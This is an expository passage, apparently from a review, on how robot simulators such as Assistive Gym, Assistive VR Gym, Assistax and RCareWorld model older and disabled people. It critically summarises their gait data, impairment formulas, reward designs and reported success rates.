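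The table gives the main results. The percentages are calculated from the survey's figures, with normal walking as 100%.

| Collection | Average speed | Knee movement, acted and normal | Steps per minute, acted and normal | Variation in speed | Variation relative to average speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xia and colleagues | 84% | 26° and 38° | 94 and 106 | 138% | 165% |
| CMU | 32% | 15° and 42° | 144 and 109 | 38% | 118% |
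| BFA | 68% | 21° and 37° | Not compared | 41% | 60% |
| 100style | 33% | 33° and 41° | Not compared | 31% | 96% |

Like older people, the actors walked more slowly and bent their knees through a smaller range. But Yu and colleagues conclude that acted walks have a higher cadence (more steps per minute) and a steadier speed than the actors' normal walking, whereas age usually lowers cadence and makes speed less steady. The higher cadence appeared only in the CMU collection, and the only other collection they could check showed the expected drop.

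The finding about steadiness is also weaker than it looks. Speed varied less in three of the four collections, but when someone walks at a third of normal speed, their speed will probably vary by fewer centimetres per second anyway. Only the BFA walks are clearly steadier relative to their average speed.

Other details are stronger evidence that the acted walks are unrealistic. In the collection by Xia and colleagues, the acted steps are only a little over half as wide as normal ones. Narrow steps require better balance, and older people tend to keep their usual step width or widen it. In the CMU clips, the actor's knees bend by different amounts, but age alone does not usually make walking lopsided. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that there is too little material to generalise from.

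A more basic problem with an acted gait is that the actor can copy how a frail person looks but still has strong legs and good balance. A frail person's short steps are partly a response to weakness, pain or fear of falling, and they may change from moment to moment as she tires or meets an obstacle. A robot trained on acted gaits could learn to expect frail people to walk slowly but never waver. It could also learn to recognise frailty by an exaggerated shuffle, and miss the many older people whose walk has changed only slightly.

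Acted clips are still better than nothing for some purposes. A robot that has to follow someone at a safe distance would learn more from a slow acted walk than from Habitat 3.0's single walking clip. Yu and colleagues advise anyone who uses young actors to decide beforehand which measurements of older people's gait to reproduce, and then to check the recordings against those measurements.

### Moving a recording into a wheelchair

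In *WheelPose*, Huang, Pei and colleagues (2024) altered existing motion recordings and asked wheelchair users to judge the results, rather than asking actors to imitate disabled people. They wanted to improve pose estimation, in which software finds a person's joints in a picture. A home robot could use pose estimation to work out where someone is and which way she is reaching. Existing software does badly with wheelchair users, partly because few appear in its training pictures.

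The team started with a large collection of recorded movements and discarded those with a lot of travel or leg movement, to avoid turning walking into wheelchair movement. It chose 100 varied motions from the rest. Researchers then wrote a description of each motion and gave the descriptions to Text2Motion, a program that generates movement from text, to produce another 100.

The software seated each figure by fixing its legs to a model wheelchair and letting the upper body move much as before. Completely still legs would look wrong, so it also rotated the lower-body joints by small random angles of up to 10 degrees. It set a new angle roughly every quarter of a clip and moved the joint smoothly from one angle to the next. A game engine placed the seated figures in front of varied backgrounds and produced 70,000 labelled pictures. This took a little over 12 hours on an ordinary desktop computer.

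Thirteen people who use wheelchairs every day, aged 26 to 56, watched the movements as animated skeletons. They rated how hard each movement would be for them and how often they made it, and said whether they knew other wheelchair users who made it. Their answers varied with their injuries. Two people with injuries high in the spine found more of the movements difficult. One of them said he props his elbows on his knees to push himself upright because he cannot use his stomach muscles. A recording of someone who can stand is unlikely to contain that movement, even if software carefully changes the person's pose to a seated one.

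The researchers then removed the lowest-rated tenth of the generated movements, which raised the score for locating joints from 64.83 to 65.53 out of 100. Removing a tenth at random raised it to 65.19, so the evaluators' choices account for only about half of the 0.7-point gain.

Synthetic pictures of wheelchair users made a much bigger difference. Huang and colleagues tested the software on 2,464 real pictures of wheelchair users from 84 YouTube videos. Training on the best version of the synthetic set raised its score for detecting people from 35.19 to 69.46 and its score for locating their joints from 63.11 to 67.93. Training on synthetic pictures of people without wheelchairs lowered the scores to 31.03 and 53.26, so the improvement came from including wheelchair users rather than just adding synthetic pictures.

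Retraining the software also introduced errors. It found ankles far more often than before but hips about 19% less often, because the wheelchair tends to hide the hips. It added legs to people who had none and sometimes detected a person in an empty wheelchair. A robot with that fault could mistake an empty wheelchair beside a bed for the person who uses it. All thirteen evaluators had spinal cord injuries, so nobody checked the movements for people who use a wheelchair because of age, stroke or muscle disease.

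WheelPose also produces images, not residents for a simulated home. Its figures don't push their chairs or get out of them, and Huang and colleagues leave the physics of wheelchair movement to later work.

### Generating an impaired walk

More recent projects try to generate the missing movements. In *LLM-Conditioned Synthesis of Pathological Gaits via Structured Gait-Language Representations*, Chandrasekaran, Kachole and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-2, a small language model, to produce walking skeletons for different kinds of impaired gait. The system measures features such as stride, asymmetry and range of motion in real examples of each kind, then uses those measurements to guide the skeletons it generates.

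Chandrasekaran and colleagues tested whether the artificial walks helped three other programs tell types of gait apart. Accuracy rose from 91.08% to 92.77% for one program and from 88.67% to 89.23% for another, but fell from 90.17% to 87.97% for the third. All three programs did worse with artificial walks alone than with real ones. The effects were small and mixed, and a walk can help a program sort gaits even if it is physically impossible. They list biomechanical checks and expert review as future work.

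*PGcGAN* (2026) also generates walks according to the type of impairment. It describes the field as relatively unexplored and reports that most earlier systems covered only particular disorders or controlled conditions. In *Diffusion-Based Generation of Gait Trajectories*, Benasco, Carballeira-Lopez and colleagues (2026) used 4,590 recorded walking cycles to train a generator that can adjust features such as step length. This could be useful for simulating a resident whose steps shorten as she tires, but the system is meant for powered leg braces and produces only leg movements.

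All three generators learn from recordings, so they can produce movements that fall between their recorded examples but are much less reliable for movements outside that range. A generator trained without recordings of people turning around with a walker is unlikely to reproduce that movement accurately.

### Why there are so few recordings

Collecting more data from older and disabled people is harder than collecting it from healthy students. Huang and colleagues note that disabled volunteers may struggle to reach the laboratory, that a wheelchair may not fit easily among the recording equipment, and that some poses could be dangerous. They cite a survey of 704 open movement datasets that found none with disabled people doing everyday tasks. Fatigue also limits what volunteers can do in the laboratory. One WheelPose evaluator said she could do many of the movements, but not for long. Researchers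 can avoid some of these problems by going to the participants. For one of the clinical datasets, they recorded 14 older adults walking in nursing homes for 60 seconds at a time.

Chandrasekaran and colleagues name privacy as a further obstacle, alongside recruitment and cost. Removing names from a recording may not be enough, because software can identify some people from the way they walk. Ordinary video can be recorded outside a laboratory, but it is even more revealing, and the tools that extract movement from it have their own bias. The method that Pavlakos and colleagues use to fit SMPL-X to photographs favours poses similar to about a million examples from three motion collections. The survey by Yu and colleagues includes two of these collections, and neither is documented as including an older adult. The method could therefore make an unusual posture look more ordinary than it was.

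Variation within each condition may be the hardest problem. Two people with Parkinson's disease can walk quite differently, and the same person may walk differently in the morning and the evening. Under the CAESAR formula, if a measurement varies twice as much within a group, the survey needs four times as many people for the same accuracy, or about 750 instead of 188. Ten conditions would need about 7,500 people, before dividing them by age or sex.

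A household simulator can start with much less data than it takes to describe a population accurately. The largest of the clinical datasets already has full-body recordings of 40 older adults walking, and recordings of 50 stroke survivors. Someone would have to convert them to the simulator's skeleton and check the terms of use. The recordings would not supply a walker or show how anyone gets out of a chair, but adding even one older volunteer's walk would double the range of walks in Habitat 3.0.

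## Assistive Gym: people with tremor, weakness and stiff joints

Motion recordings matter less in a care simulator, where the person usually sits in a wheelchair or lies in bed while the robot works on one arm or brings something to the mouth. *Assistive Gym* (Erickson, Gangaram and colleagues, 2019) represents tremor, weakness and stiff joints with three short formulas instead of motion clips. The simulator is free software for training robots to help with activities of daily living (ADLs), basic self-care tasks such as eating, washing and dressing. Charles Kemp, one of the researchers, also worked for and partly owned Hello Robot, the maker of Stretch.

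Assistive Gym computes movement from forces, so a robot can move a simulated person's arm by pushing it, and the simulator can measure how hard the robot pushed. Habitat 3.0 cannot do this with its kinematic humanoid.

### Six tasks, four robots and two bodies

The simulator has six tasks:

- Itch scratching: the robot reaches a random spot on the person's right arm with a small tool and scratches it.
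- Bed bathing: the robot wipes the right arm of someone lying in bed. Markers 3 centimetres apart show which parts it has cleaned.
- Feeding: the robot brings a spoon to the person's mouth. Small spheres stand in for food.
- Drinking: the robot tips a cup of small spheres into the person's mouth.
- Dressing: the robot pulls the sleeve of a hospital gown up the left arm.
- Arm lifting: the person's right arm hangs off the bed, and the robot lifts it back beside the body.

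Erickson and colleagues tried each task with four commercial robots, the two-armed PR2 and Baxter and the single-armed Sawyer and Jaco. In the four tasks with a wheelchair, the Jaco is mounted on the wheelchair. For the other robots, the simulator tests 100 random positions around the person and picks the one from which the arm can reach the most target points without hitting anything. The robot then stays there and moves only its arms.

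The simulated person has 40 controllable joints in the head, torso, arms, waist and legs. The simulator has one male and one female body, each with 50th-percentile size, weight and joint limits. How far one joint can turn depends on the position of the others, so fixed limits for each joint would still allow some impossible poses. A small neural network trained on motion recordings checks the arms at every step. If it classifies a pose as impossible, the simulator returns the arm to its previous position.

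### Three impairments as formulas

The simulator creates each person by randomly picking one of the two bodies and one of three impairments.

Tremor adds an offset to the joint angles the person is aiming for:

q_t = q̄ + ε × (−1)^(t mod 2)

Here q̄ is the intended angle, t counts time steps, and ε is an angle between 0 and 20 degrees that the simulator draws once for each person. The last factor is 1 on even steps and −1 on odd steps. Suppose a woman means to hold her elbow at 90 degrees and her ε is 8 degrees. Her target then alternates between 98 and 82 degrees, completing five full cycles a second at ten steps a second. If her forearm is 25 centimetres long, her wrist would swing about 3.5 centimetres to either side, though the actual swing may be smaller because the joint needs time to reach its target.

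Assistive Gym models weakness by multiplying each joint's maximum torque (turning force) by a factor β between 0.25 and 1. This β is unrelated to the shape numbers in SMPL-X. If a shoulder can normally produce 20 newton-metres and β is 0.4, the weakened shoulder can produce only 8. Holding an arm straight out to the side takes about 10 newton-metres if the arm weighs 3.5 kilograms and its centre of mass is 30 centimetres from the shoulder. This person cannot hold it there, so either the robot has to reach the arm where it rests or the person has to bend the elbow to bring the weight closer to the shoulder.

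Assistive Gym simulates stiffness by multiplying both limits of each joint by a factor γ between 0.5 and 1. Someone who could turn their head 70 degrees each way can turn it only 42 degrees if γ is 0.6. An elbow that normally bends from 0 degrees (straight) to 140 bends only to 70 if γ is 0.5, which is not enough to bring a hand to the mouth.

The formulas take little computation and need no recordings of disabled volunteers. A robot can train with thousands of slightly different simulated people in one run.

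The simulated impairments also leave out a lot. The stiffness formula always shrinks a joint's range towards zero, so if zero means straight, a simulated elbow or knee can always straighten, unlike one that a contracture keeps permanently bent. The single factor β weakens every joint equally, whereas a stroke often weakens one side of the body. The simulated tremor has the same size and rhythm all day. No simulated person has two impairments or is completely paralysed. If the three impairments are equally likely, only about one simulated person in nine has less than half of normal strength.

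Erickson and colleagues didn't break their results down by impairment either, so their success rates can't show whether tremor was harder for the robots than weakness.

### Task success and comfort in one reward

At every step, the robot receives a reward with two parts, r = r_R + r_H. The first part, r_R, measures progress on the task, such as moving the spoon closer to the mouth. The second, r_H, is never positive. It represents the person's preferences by subtracting a weighted cost for each of seven things:

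- moving the gripper fast (weight 0.25)
- pressing on the body away from the target (0.01)
- pressing with more than 10 newtons at the target (0.05)
- spilling food or water on the person (1)
- putting food or water into the mouth too fast (1)
- pulling clothing against the body (0.01)
- applying high pressure with a large tool (0.01)

Each task uses only the penalties that apply to it. The speed penalty is based on the sum of the left and right grippers' speeds, and for a single-armed robot the formula counts the same gripper twice. A Jaco that moves at 0.1 metres per second therefore loses 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.05 points per step, or 10 points if it moves throughout a 200-step episode. The robots' average totals for feeding a static person were between 84 and 109, so a 10-point loss matters but is small enough that a robot can still move and score well.

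An earlier dressing project shows why the comfort part is necessary. In *Learning to Collaborate from Simulation for Robot-Assisted Dressing*, Clegg, Erickson and colleagues (2019) first used a reward designed for a simulated person who dresses alone. Their robots learned to shove the person or stretch the gown against the neck. But when they applied a strong force penalty from the start of training, the robot learned to hold the gown just out of reach, so it never succeeded. Training without the strong penalty and adding it afterwards worked better. The share of episodes in which contact force stayed below 50 newtons rose from 9% to 95% for an able-bodied person, but only from 33% to 65% for a weak one.

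"Preferences" is a loose term for these penalties, since every person in Assistive Gym has the same ones. The simulator penalises a force of 12 newtons on the arm equally whether the person is robust or frail. Real limits on contact force are a matter for safety standards.

### Results with a person who keeps still

Erickson and colleagues trained a separate policy for each robot and task, 24 in all. They trained each policy for 50,000 episodes of 20 seconds. Training took about two hours for itch scratching, 19 hours for drinking and six days for dressing, because cloth is slow to simulate. They ran the training three times for each robot and task, kept the best policy and tested it over 100 episodes.

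In these tests, the person tried to hold one pose. The table gives the success rate of whichever robot had the highest average reward, and the results for an active person.

| Task | Static person | Active person | Gain in percentage points | Best robot, static and active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Itch scratching | 54% | 68% | 14 | Jaco, Jaco |
| Bed bathing | 24% | 81% | 57 | Sawyer, Jaco |
| Feeding | 88% | 99% | 11 | Baxter, PR2 |
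| Drinking | 72% | 79% | 7 | Sawyer, PR2 |
| Dressing | 26% | 89% | 63 | PR2, Sawyer |
| Arm lifting | 8% | Not tested | Not tested | PR2, none |

A robot succeeds at feeding or drinking if at least 75% of the food or water reaches the mouth. For itch scratching, it has to make 25 scratching motions near the itch. The bar for bathing is much lower, since the robot has to wipe off only 30% of the markers. Even the 81% success rate therefore means only that the robot usually washed at least about a third of one arm.

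In the arm-lifting task, the robots often lifted the arm with the thin edge of their tool. This concentrated the pressure on a small area and brought a large penalty.

### Training the person as well

Erickson and colleagues produced the active person in the table by training two policies at the same time, one for the robot and one for the person, a method taken from Clegg and colleagues' work on dressing. Each policy has its own observations and actions. For example, the robot senses its own joint angles and the person senses theirs, and the person can move either ten joints of the arm and upper body or four in the head. Both policies receive the same reward. If the person turns an arm so that the robot can scratch underneath it, the score goes up for both, and the learning algorithm makes that movement more likely.

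Erickson and colleagues report that success rose by 30.4% on average. This is a gain in percentage points, from 52.8% to 83.2%, and the relative increase is about 58%. The five gains in the table total 152 points, and bathing and dressing account for 120 of them.

The comparison is also between different robots in four of the five tasks, because the best robot changed. Average reward rose in 16 of the 20 combinations of robot and task, but Baxter's reward for itch scratching fell from 225 to 83.

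The gain doesn't show how much the robots improved, because the person took over part of the work, such as turning an arm over. Erickson and colleagues could have separated the two effects by pairing the jointly trained robots with a static person, but they report no such test. They left out arm lifting because an active person could often put the arm back on the bed without help, unlike someone who needs a robot for that task.

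Simulating cooperation makes sense because people who need help with washing usually want it to go well, and many can do part of the task themselves. A robot trained only with motionless people would get no practice at working with someone who helps.

The simulated person cooperates unusually well. It has trained with this particular robot for 50,000 episodes, solely to maximize the robot's reward. It is never startled, sore or tired, and it never chooses to stop. A new user would have none of that practice, and a resident with dementia might not understand why the arm is coming towards them.

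Joint training can also produce a simulated person who does the task without the robot's help. In the appendix to *Learning Representations that Enable Generalization in Assistive Tasks* (2022), He, Raghunathan and colleagues describe adding a penalty for the person's effort in the itch-scratching task. With a higher penalty, the simulated person was more likely to hold out the itchy spot for the robot and less likely to scratch it herself.

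### When the robot trains only with able-bodied people

Clegg and colleagues had already tested a robot on impairments that were missing from its training. They modeled the impairments slightly differently from Assistive Gym. Tremor shifted each joint's target by up to 15% of its range, and weakness left the dressing arm with 10% to 60% of its strength. The simulator set the elbow's upper and lower limits separately, so it could represent an elbow stuck in a bent position, which Assistive Gym's formula cannot.

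The researchers first trained a robot and a simulated able-bodied person to put one of the person's arms into a hospital gown, and the pair succeeded every time. They then gave the person impairments without further training. Success stayed at 100% with tremor but fell to 53% with weakness and 57% with a stiff elbow. Policies trained with a stiff elbow succeeded in 95% to 99% of episodes, depending on the elbow's range of motion. Policies trained with weakness reached 99% in one test but did worst with the weakest people.

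This is the most direct evidence so far that leaving impaired people out of training makes a robot worse at helping them. But it probably overstates the robot's share of the problem, because the simulated person had also trained with full strength. Unlike someone who has lived with weakness for years, she had never learned to use a weak arm.

Clegg and colleagues also noticed that it matters how many impaired people a robot meets. They left people with more than 60% of normal strength out of the weakness training because those people could dress easily and gave the robot little practice with impairment. Assistive Gym draws strength evenly between 25% and 100%, so more than half of its weak people are in the range that Clegg and colleagues left out. Full strength may not mean the same in both simulators, but the problem is similar to that of the walker that robots rarely see in the hallway.

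The dressing study ended with a test on real robots. The researchers trained a PR2 in Assistive Gym, then had it pull a gown sleeve onto the arm of a Meka, a humanoid robot that stood in for a person with tremor. The PR2 succeeded in 18 of 20 trials with the arm straight and in all 20 with the elbow bent at 45 degrees. The force at its gripper never exceeded 8.35 newtons. For calibration, the researchers used real-world data from only one manually controlled dressing trial, which helped them set the properties of the cloth.

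A policy from Assistive Gym can therefore work outside the simulator. The test shows that the simulated robot and cloth were realistic enough, but it provides little evidence about whether the simulated person was, because the Meka was programmed only to hold still.

### Eight real people in virtual reality

*Assistive VR Gym* (Erickson, Gu and Kemp, 2020) tested the simulated person more directly by putting real people in her place. Participants wore a virtual-reality headset and held a controller in each hand. The simulator scaled the virtual body to each participant's height and moved its head, waist and arms to match theirs. Participants sat in a real wheelchair or lay on a real hospital bed while a virtual robot fed, scratched or washed them. They could see the robot's arm approaching without any risk of being hurt by it.

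The researchers started with slightly modified versions of the PR2 and Jaco policies they had released with Assistive Gym. All of these policies had been trained with people who did not move. Lab members tried them first, and some of the robots failed in odd ways. During bed bathing, the PR2 moved away from the person. The Jaco sometimes reached behind the wheelchair instead of scratching the itch.

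The cause was the simulated people the robots had trained with, who had only two torso heights, one male and one female, and whose waist posture never varied. Real people vary in height and lean. The researchers changed the simulator so that torso height varied between 50 and 70 centimetres for men and between 44 and 64 for women, and each of the three waist joints started at a random angle of up to 10 degrees in either direction. They then retrained all the policies.

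The formal study had eight participants, four women and four men aged 19 to 24, none of them disabled. Each did 16 trials of 20 seconds in random order, one for every combination of four tasks, two robots and two policies (original and revised). The table gives the success rates.

| Robot and task | Original policy, simulated people | Original policy, real people | Revised policy, real people |
|---|---|---|---|
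| PR2, feeding | 77% | 100% | 100% |
| PR2, drinking | 59% | 75% | 75% |
| PR2, itch scratching | 35% | 25% | 45% |
| PR2, bed bathing | 13% | 0% | 0% |
| Jaco, feeding | 75% | 63% | 45% |
| Jaco, drinking | 32% | 0% | 42% |
| Jaco, itch scratching | 48% | 0% | 62% |
| Jaco, bed bathing | 28% | 0% | 0% |

In simulation, the original policies for the PR2 and the Jaco performed equally well, each succeeding 46% of the time on average. With real people, the PR2 succeeded 50% of the time and the Jaco only 16%.

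Retraining raised the PR2's average to 55% and the Jaco's to 37%. On average, participants disagreed that the original policies had helped them successfully and agreed that the revised ones had. They also rated the revised policies as safer and more comfortable. With simulated people, however, the revised policies scored about the same as the original ones, whose scores had not revealed the fault.

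The size of the improvement is uncertain. Bathing still never succeeded, and the Jaco got worse at feeding. With eight participants and one trial each, success rates should be multiples of 12.5%, but 45% and 42% are not, and the researchers don't explain why. Participants also practised each task with a revised policy before the trials, which may have made those policies feel more familiar. Because the researchers changed torso height and waist angle together, it is unclear which caused more of the failures.

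Erickson and colleagues also compared the simulated torso heights directly with the participants'. The original heights differed significantly (p < 0.001), but the revised ones did not (p = 0.29). The second result is weak evidence of a good match, because a study of only eight people can easily miss a difference.

The corrections made the simulated people more like the eight participants, who were all young and able-bodied, with torsos between 51 and 58 centimetres tall. A pronounced stoop lowers the head and moves it forward, possibly by more than a 10-degree bend at the waist allows for. If ordinary differences in height and posture could send the Jaco behind the wheelchair, a robot trained without stooped people may do no better when it assists one. The method would work just as well with older participants, and a few pilot sessions were enough to find the main fault.

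### Partners who move differently

Later researchers have used the itch-scratching task to study the more general problem of how a robot copes with people who behave differently from the partners it trained with.

He and colleagues trained robots with simulated people whose itches were on three quarters of the arm area, then tested the robots with people whose itches were on the remaining quarter. In the simplest version, a standard policy with a short memory earned a normalised reward of 0.79 with the familiar group and 0.25 with the new one. With the researchers' own method, the reward fell less, from 0.75 to 0.48. Their robot learns to predict the person's next movement from the last few steps, and uses what it has learned to infer what kind of person it is helping. It can keep adjusting these predictions with a new user because it only needs to observe how the user moves.

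When He and colleagues also varied how active the people were, their method scored only 0.34 with the familiar group and 0.25 with the new one. They say realistic human movement in physical contact with robots is an unsolved problem.

A second project looked for failures deliberately. He, Erickson and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Assistive Robustness Via the Natural-Adversarial Frontier*, began with a robot that succeeded almost every time with its training partner. They then trained new simulated people to make it fail while still moving naturally. Each new person maximised

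−R − λ × D

where R is the robot's reward and D measures how far the new person's movements differ from the original partner's. If λ is zero, the person simply sabotages the robot. If λ is very large, the person copies the original partner. By training 54 people with different values of λ, the researchers could plot how badly the robot did at each level of naturalness.

They found many failures among people who moved fairly naturally by this measure. To check the result, they had eight newcomers use the robot in virtual reality, and one of the researchers tried to provoke a collision with it. At the same level of naturalness, the computer search found worse failures than the newcomers or the researcher did. With one policy, the researcher could make the robot start spinning just by stretching out an arm.

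Further training on the failures lowered the area under the curve from 0.630 to 0.473 (lower is better), and the robot still always succeeded with its usual partner. Training with three different partners lowered the area to 0.584 but cut success to 83%. The prediction method from 2022 scored 0.668, slightly worse than ordinary training, although the researchers write that both earlier methods improved on ordinary training.

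The test's definition of "natural" is its weak point for older and disabled people. It compares movements with 40 recorded episodes of one simulated person, so a real tremor, or a slow reach from a stiff shoulder, could count as unnatural because that simulated person never moved that way. He and colleagues acknowledge that the measure is limited by the quality of the simulated people it relies on, and suggest using recordings of real people instead.

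### Assistive Gym in 2026

In *Improving Assistive Robotics with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Jakhotiya and Haque (2022) retrained robots on three of Assistive Gym's tasks and matched or exceeded the published scores, though the newer learning methods they tried helped less than they had hoped.

By 2026, Assistive Gym's main weakness was speed. *Assistax* (Hinckeldey, Fosong and colleagues, 2025) presents a successor that runs entirely on a graphics processor, and the current version of the paper, which cites work from 2026, still uses Assistive Gym as the point of comparison. Assistax simulates bed bathing up to 412 times as fast, but that figure compares 1,024 copies on a graphics processor with a single copy on an ordinary processor. A full training run of 40 million steps is 25 times as fast, taking about 20 minutes instead of 8.3 hours, though the researchers call even this comparison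 only indicative.

Assistax keeps the tremor, weakness and limited range of motion from Assistive Gym. It drops dressing, because simulating cloth would slow it down too much, and adds tooth brushing. The person can move only three joints in the right arm or two in the head. Preferences differ between people, unlike in Assistive Gym. One person may like a light, slow touch and another a firmer one, and some mind more than others if the robot keeps breaking contact and poking them again.

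Hinckeldey and colleagues used joint training to create 630 simulated people for each task, with various preferences and seven combinations of disabilities. When they swapped partners between pairs, some robots and people were incompatible. One robot and person did well together after joint training, but neither did well with any other partner. This supports the suspicion that joint training can teach partners habits that work only with each other, as well as how to cooperate.

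The researchers also trained robots with five of these people and tested them with the other 625. The robots did noticeably worse with the new people, almost entirely because they failed to adapt to new preferences. The researchers had deliberately made the test hard by training with the five people who cared most about speed. The gap shrank considerably when they trained the robots with more people or chose the people at random, much as varied partners had helped the robots in Habitat 3.0. The result comes only from simulated people with disabilities that affect one arm.

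### Outside the chair and the bed

Assistive Gym models a resident's body far better than Habitat 3.0 does, but it has no house, only a wheelchair or a bed. The wheelchair never rolls, so the simulator doesn't model how much room it needs to turn or whether it would get stuck in a doorway. Assistax models wheelchairs and beds as plain boxes.

The simulated person is always sitting or lying down, so she never stands up, walks or falls. She also never forgets what the robot is doing. In the itch-scratching studies, the simulator gives her the exact position of the robot's gripper, so she can't fail to see it. RCareWorld, a later care simulator, adds simulated homes.

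In Assistive Gym, the robot's only job is to help the person it is touching. None of the tasks involve work such as tidying a hallway while the person sits nearby, and the reward does not depend on what the person could reach afterwards.

Developers of household simulators could still use some of this work. A developer who added seated reaches to Habitat 3.0 could use the stiffness formula to limit how far a simulated woman's joints move and the weakness formula to rule out poses she couldn't hold. The simulator could then check whether she could reach the handles of her walker.

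## RCareWorld and later care simulators

*RCareWorld* (Ye, Xu and colleagues, 2022) adds the homes that Assistive Gym lacks. It places simulated people with measured impairments in whole houses, along with the lifts, ramps and boards that help them move about. Ye, Xu and colleagues compared it with 15 other simulators and credited none of those with assistive devices or homes adapted for care. This is fair about the homes but strict about the devices, since Assistive Gym does have a wheelchair.

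### Six people, measured joint by joint

RCareWorld's six simulated care recipients are modelled on real people with invented names. Their measurements come from a companion project at Cornell University, which Madan, Jenamani and colleagues (2022), in *SPARCS*, describe as a way for engineers, disabled people and caregivers to plan care robots together. The six have these conditions:

- Morgan: a stroke in the brainstem, which left him unable to speak or use his arms and legs
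- Jose: a spinal cord injury at the top of the neck (C1–C3)
- Natalia: a spinal cord injury in the middle of the neck (C4–C5)
- Daniel: a spinal cord injury at the base of the neck (C6–C7)
- Kim: cerebral palsy, a movement disorder that begins at or around birth
- Karan: hemiplegia, or paralysis of one side of the body, in his case the left

The list does not include dementia, sight loss, hearing loss or the frailty of old age. Morgan was 58 at the time and had his stroke at 40. None of the six represents someone who can stand and walk, but only with a walker and not for long.

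RCareWorld is much more specific than Assistive Gym about the conditions it does cover, starting with joint limits. Clinicians measure both the active range of motion, which is how far a person can move a joint on her own, and the passive range, which is how far someone else can move it. Suppose Natalia can raise her arm 40 degrees, but a caregiver can gently raise it to 110. A robot that waits for her to lift her arm into a sleeve can use only 40 degrees of motion, while a robot that supports her arm can use all 110. Assistive Gym has a single range for each joint, so it can't represent this difference. RCareWorld has two files for each person, one with active limits and one with passive limits, covering 52 joints.

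RCareWorld can also move the joints with simulated muscles. The force from the contracting part of a muscle is

F = a × F_max × f_L × f_V

where a is how strongly the muscle is working, F_max is the most force it can produce while its length stays the same, and f_L and f_V adjust for its length and its speed of contraction. To set F_max, Ye and colleagues used the results of manual muscle tests, in which a clinician pushes against a limb and grades the muscle, usually from 0 (no contraction) to 5 (normal). They can therefore weaken Karan's left arm and leave his right arm strong, whereas Assistive Gym weakens every joint equally.

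Ye and colleagues convert the muscle grades into force in equal steps, which probably makes weak people too strong. Grade 3 means that a muscle can just move the limb against gravity, with no extra load. If a forearm and hand weigh 1.5 kilograms and their centre of mass is 17 centimetres from the elbow, holding them level takes about 2.5 newton-metres. A healthy elbow might produce 50 newton-metres. Grade 3 would then be about 5% of normal strength, but converting in equal steps from 0 to 5 sets it at 60%. The simulated person could push a robot's arm away when a real person with the same grade could not. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that the grades are subjective, and suggest using electrical recordings of muscle activity instead.

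Madan and colleagues tested whether measurements like these help a robot feed Natalia. One version of the robot's program searched the head positions Natalia can reach for a place to offer the food. Another searched all the positions open to someone with a fully mobile neck, and a simpler one always aimed at the same reachable position. The version that used Natalia's own limits always found a workable path and required her to move her neck the least. The fixed position also had a high success rate, so the main benefit of the measurements was to save her effort.

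Madan and colleagues recommend that a description of a care recipient include attention, memory and decision-making, which a developer could base on two standard dementia screening tests, the MMSE and SLUMS. They also recommend including involuntary movement. Morgan, for example, has occasional spasms, and his caregivers have to make sure his limbs don't hit the bathroom walls. RCareWorld takes body dimensions, weight, joint ranges and muscle grades from this project, but no cognitive scores or spasms. Its users can set a person's temperature, blood pressure and heart rate, and program gestures with a behaviour tree, a branching plan of what to do next. A developer could write a tree in which the person forgets an instruction, but none of the six comes with one.

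### Sixteen houses and three kinds of door

The 16 houses are adapted from Matterport3D, a collection of three-dimensional scans of real buildings, and each has three versions. Level 1 is the house as scanned, level 2 ("partially barrier-free") changes some of the objects that people use most, and level 3 ("completely barrier-free") includes every modification the builders could make. The builders worked from a manual on universal design and advice from occupational therapists. Typical changes are wider doorways, lifts on the stairs, and space under the counters for a wheelchair user's knees.

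The equipment includes a manual wheelchair, a wheelchair lift with a ramp, a hospital bed, a bench for getting into the bath and a board for sliding from one seat to another. It also includes Hoyer lifts, wheeled hoists that raise a person in a sling, and a ceiling-mounted version. The list does not include a walker or a cane.

The type of door in a home changes the robot's task. In a level 1 house, the door has a round knob, so the robot has to line up its gripper, close it firmly and twist. A level 2 door has a lever, which the robot can push down even with its gripper closed. A level 3 door slides, so the robot has to pull it sideways. For a knob or lever, the robot's reward increases as it turns the handle further, while for a sliding door it increases as the door gets closer to its open position. A robot trained only in unmodified homes could learn a grip and twist that is no use on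 a sliding door. Some residents who can't turn a knob can manage a lever by themselves, so they may not need the robot's help.

In the task Ye and colleagues call "ambulating", a robot arm mounted on a wheelchair must turn a door's knob or lever far enough, or open a sliding door. Nobody walks or rolls through the doorway, so a robot could succeed even if the doorway were too narrow for the chair.

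The houses also look larger than many people's homes. They have 59 bedrooms and 70 bathrooms in total, or nearly four bedrooms and more than four bathrooms each. Morgan's real house has a small bathroom, which is one reason his spasms are dangerous there.

### What the robots managed

The other five benchmark tasks are closer to those in Assistive Gym. For each task, Ye and colleagues trained five policies and ran 100 trials with each policy. The table gives the average success rates.

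| Task | Simulated person | What counts as success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeding | Karan | The spoon gets close to his mouth with the food still on it | 92% |
| Washing | Natalia | The sponge reaches her elbow without too much force | 99% |
| Dressing | Daniel | The robot pulls a pair of shorts up his leg while a caregiver lifts it | 93% |
| Repositioning an arm | Jose | The arm hanging beside the wheelchair ends up on the armrest | 65% |
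| Toileting | None | The toilet lid opens past a set angle | 83% |

These rates are mostly higher than Assistive Gym's, but the tasks are easier. Washing counts as a success once the sponge has travelled down the upper arm, however much skin it missed, and feeding counts as a success before the food enters the mouth. Each robot also worked only with the person it had trained with, so the results don't show whether a robot that can wash Natalia could wash Kim. Kim and Morgan, for whom involuntary movement is most likely to matter, don't appear in any of the five. Kim has cerebral palsy, in which such movement is common, and Morgan has spasms.

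The rewards for dressing and arm repositioning depend only on distance to the target. A robot that gripped Jose's arm painfully while lifting it would lose no points. Clegg and colleagues' first dressing robots shoved people for the same reason. RCareWorld's people are more realistic than Assistive Gym's, but its rewards for these two tasks depend less on how the robot treats them.

Detailed bodies also take longer to simulate. With one person nodding in an empty scene, RCareWorld ran at 507 frames a second for a skeleton alone and 447 with muscles, a drop of 12%. Giving the skeleton soft tissue that dents under pressure cut the rate to 87, a drop of 83%. If every training step needs one frame, the 40 million steps used for Assistax would take about 22 hours with the skeleton, 25 with muscles and more than five days with soft tissue. The tests included no robot or house, but they also ran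 only a single copy of the simulation on an ordinary processor. Modelling weakness muscle by muscle therefore adds little computing time. Soft tissue adds much more, but a robot may need it to learn how pressure spreads across someone's skin.

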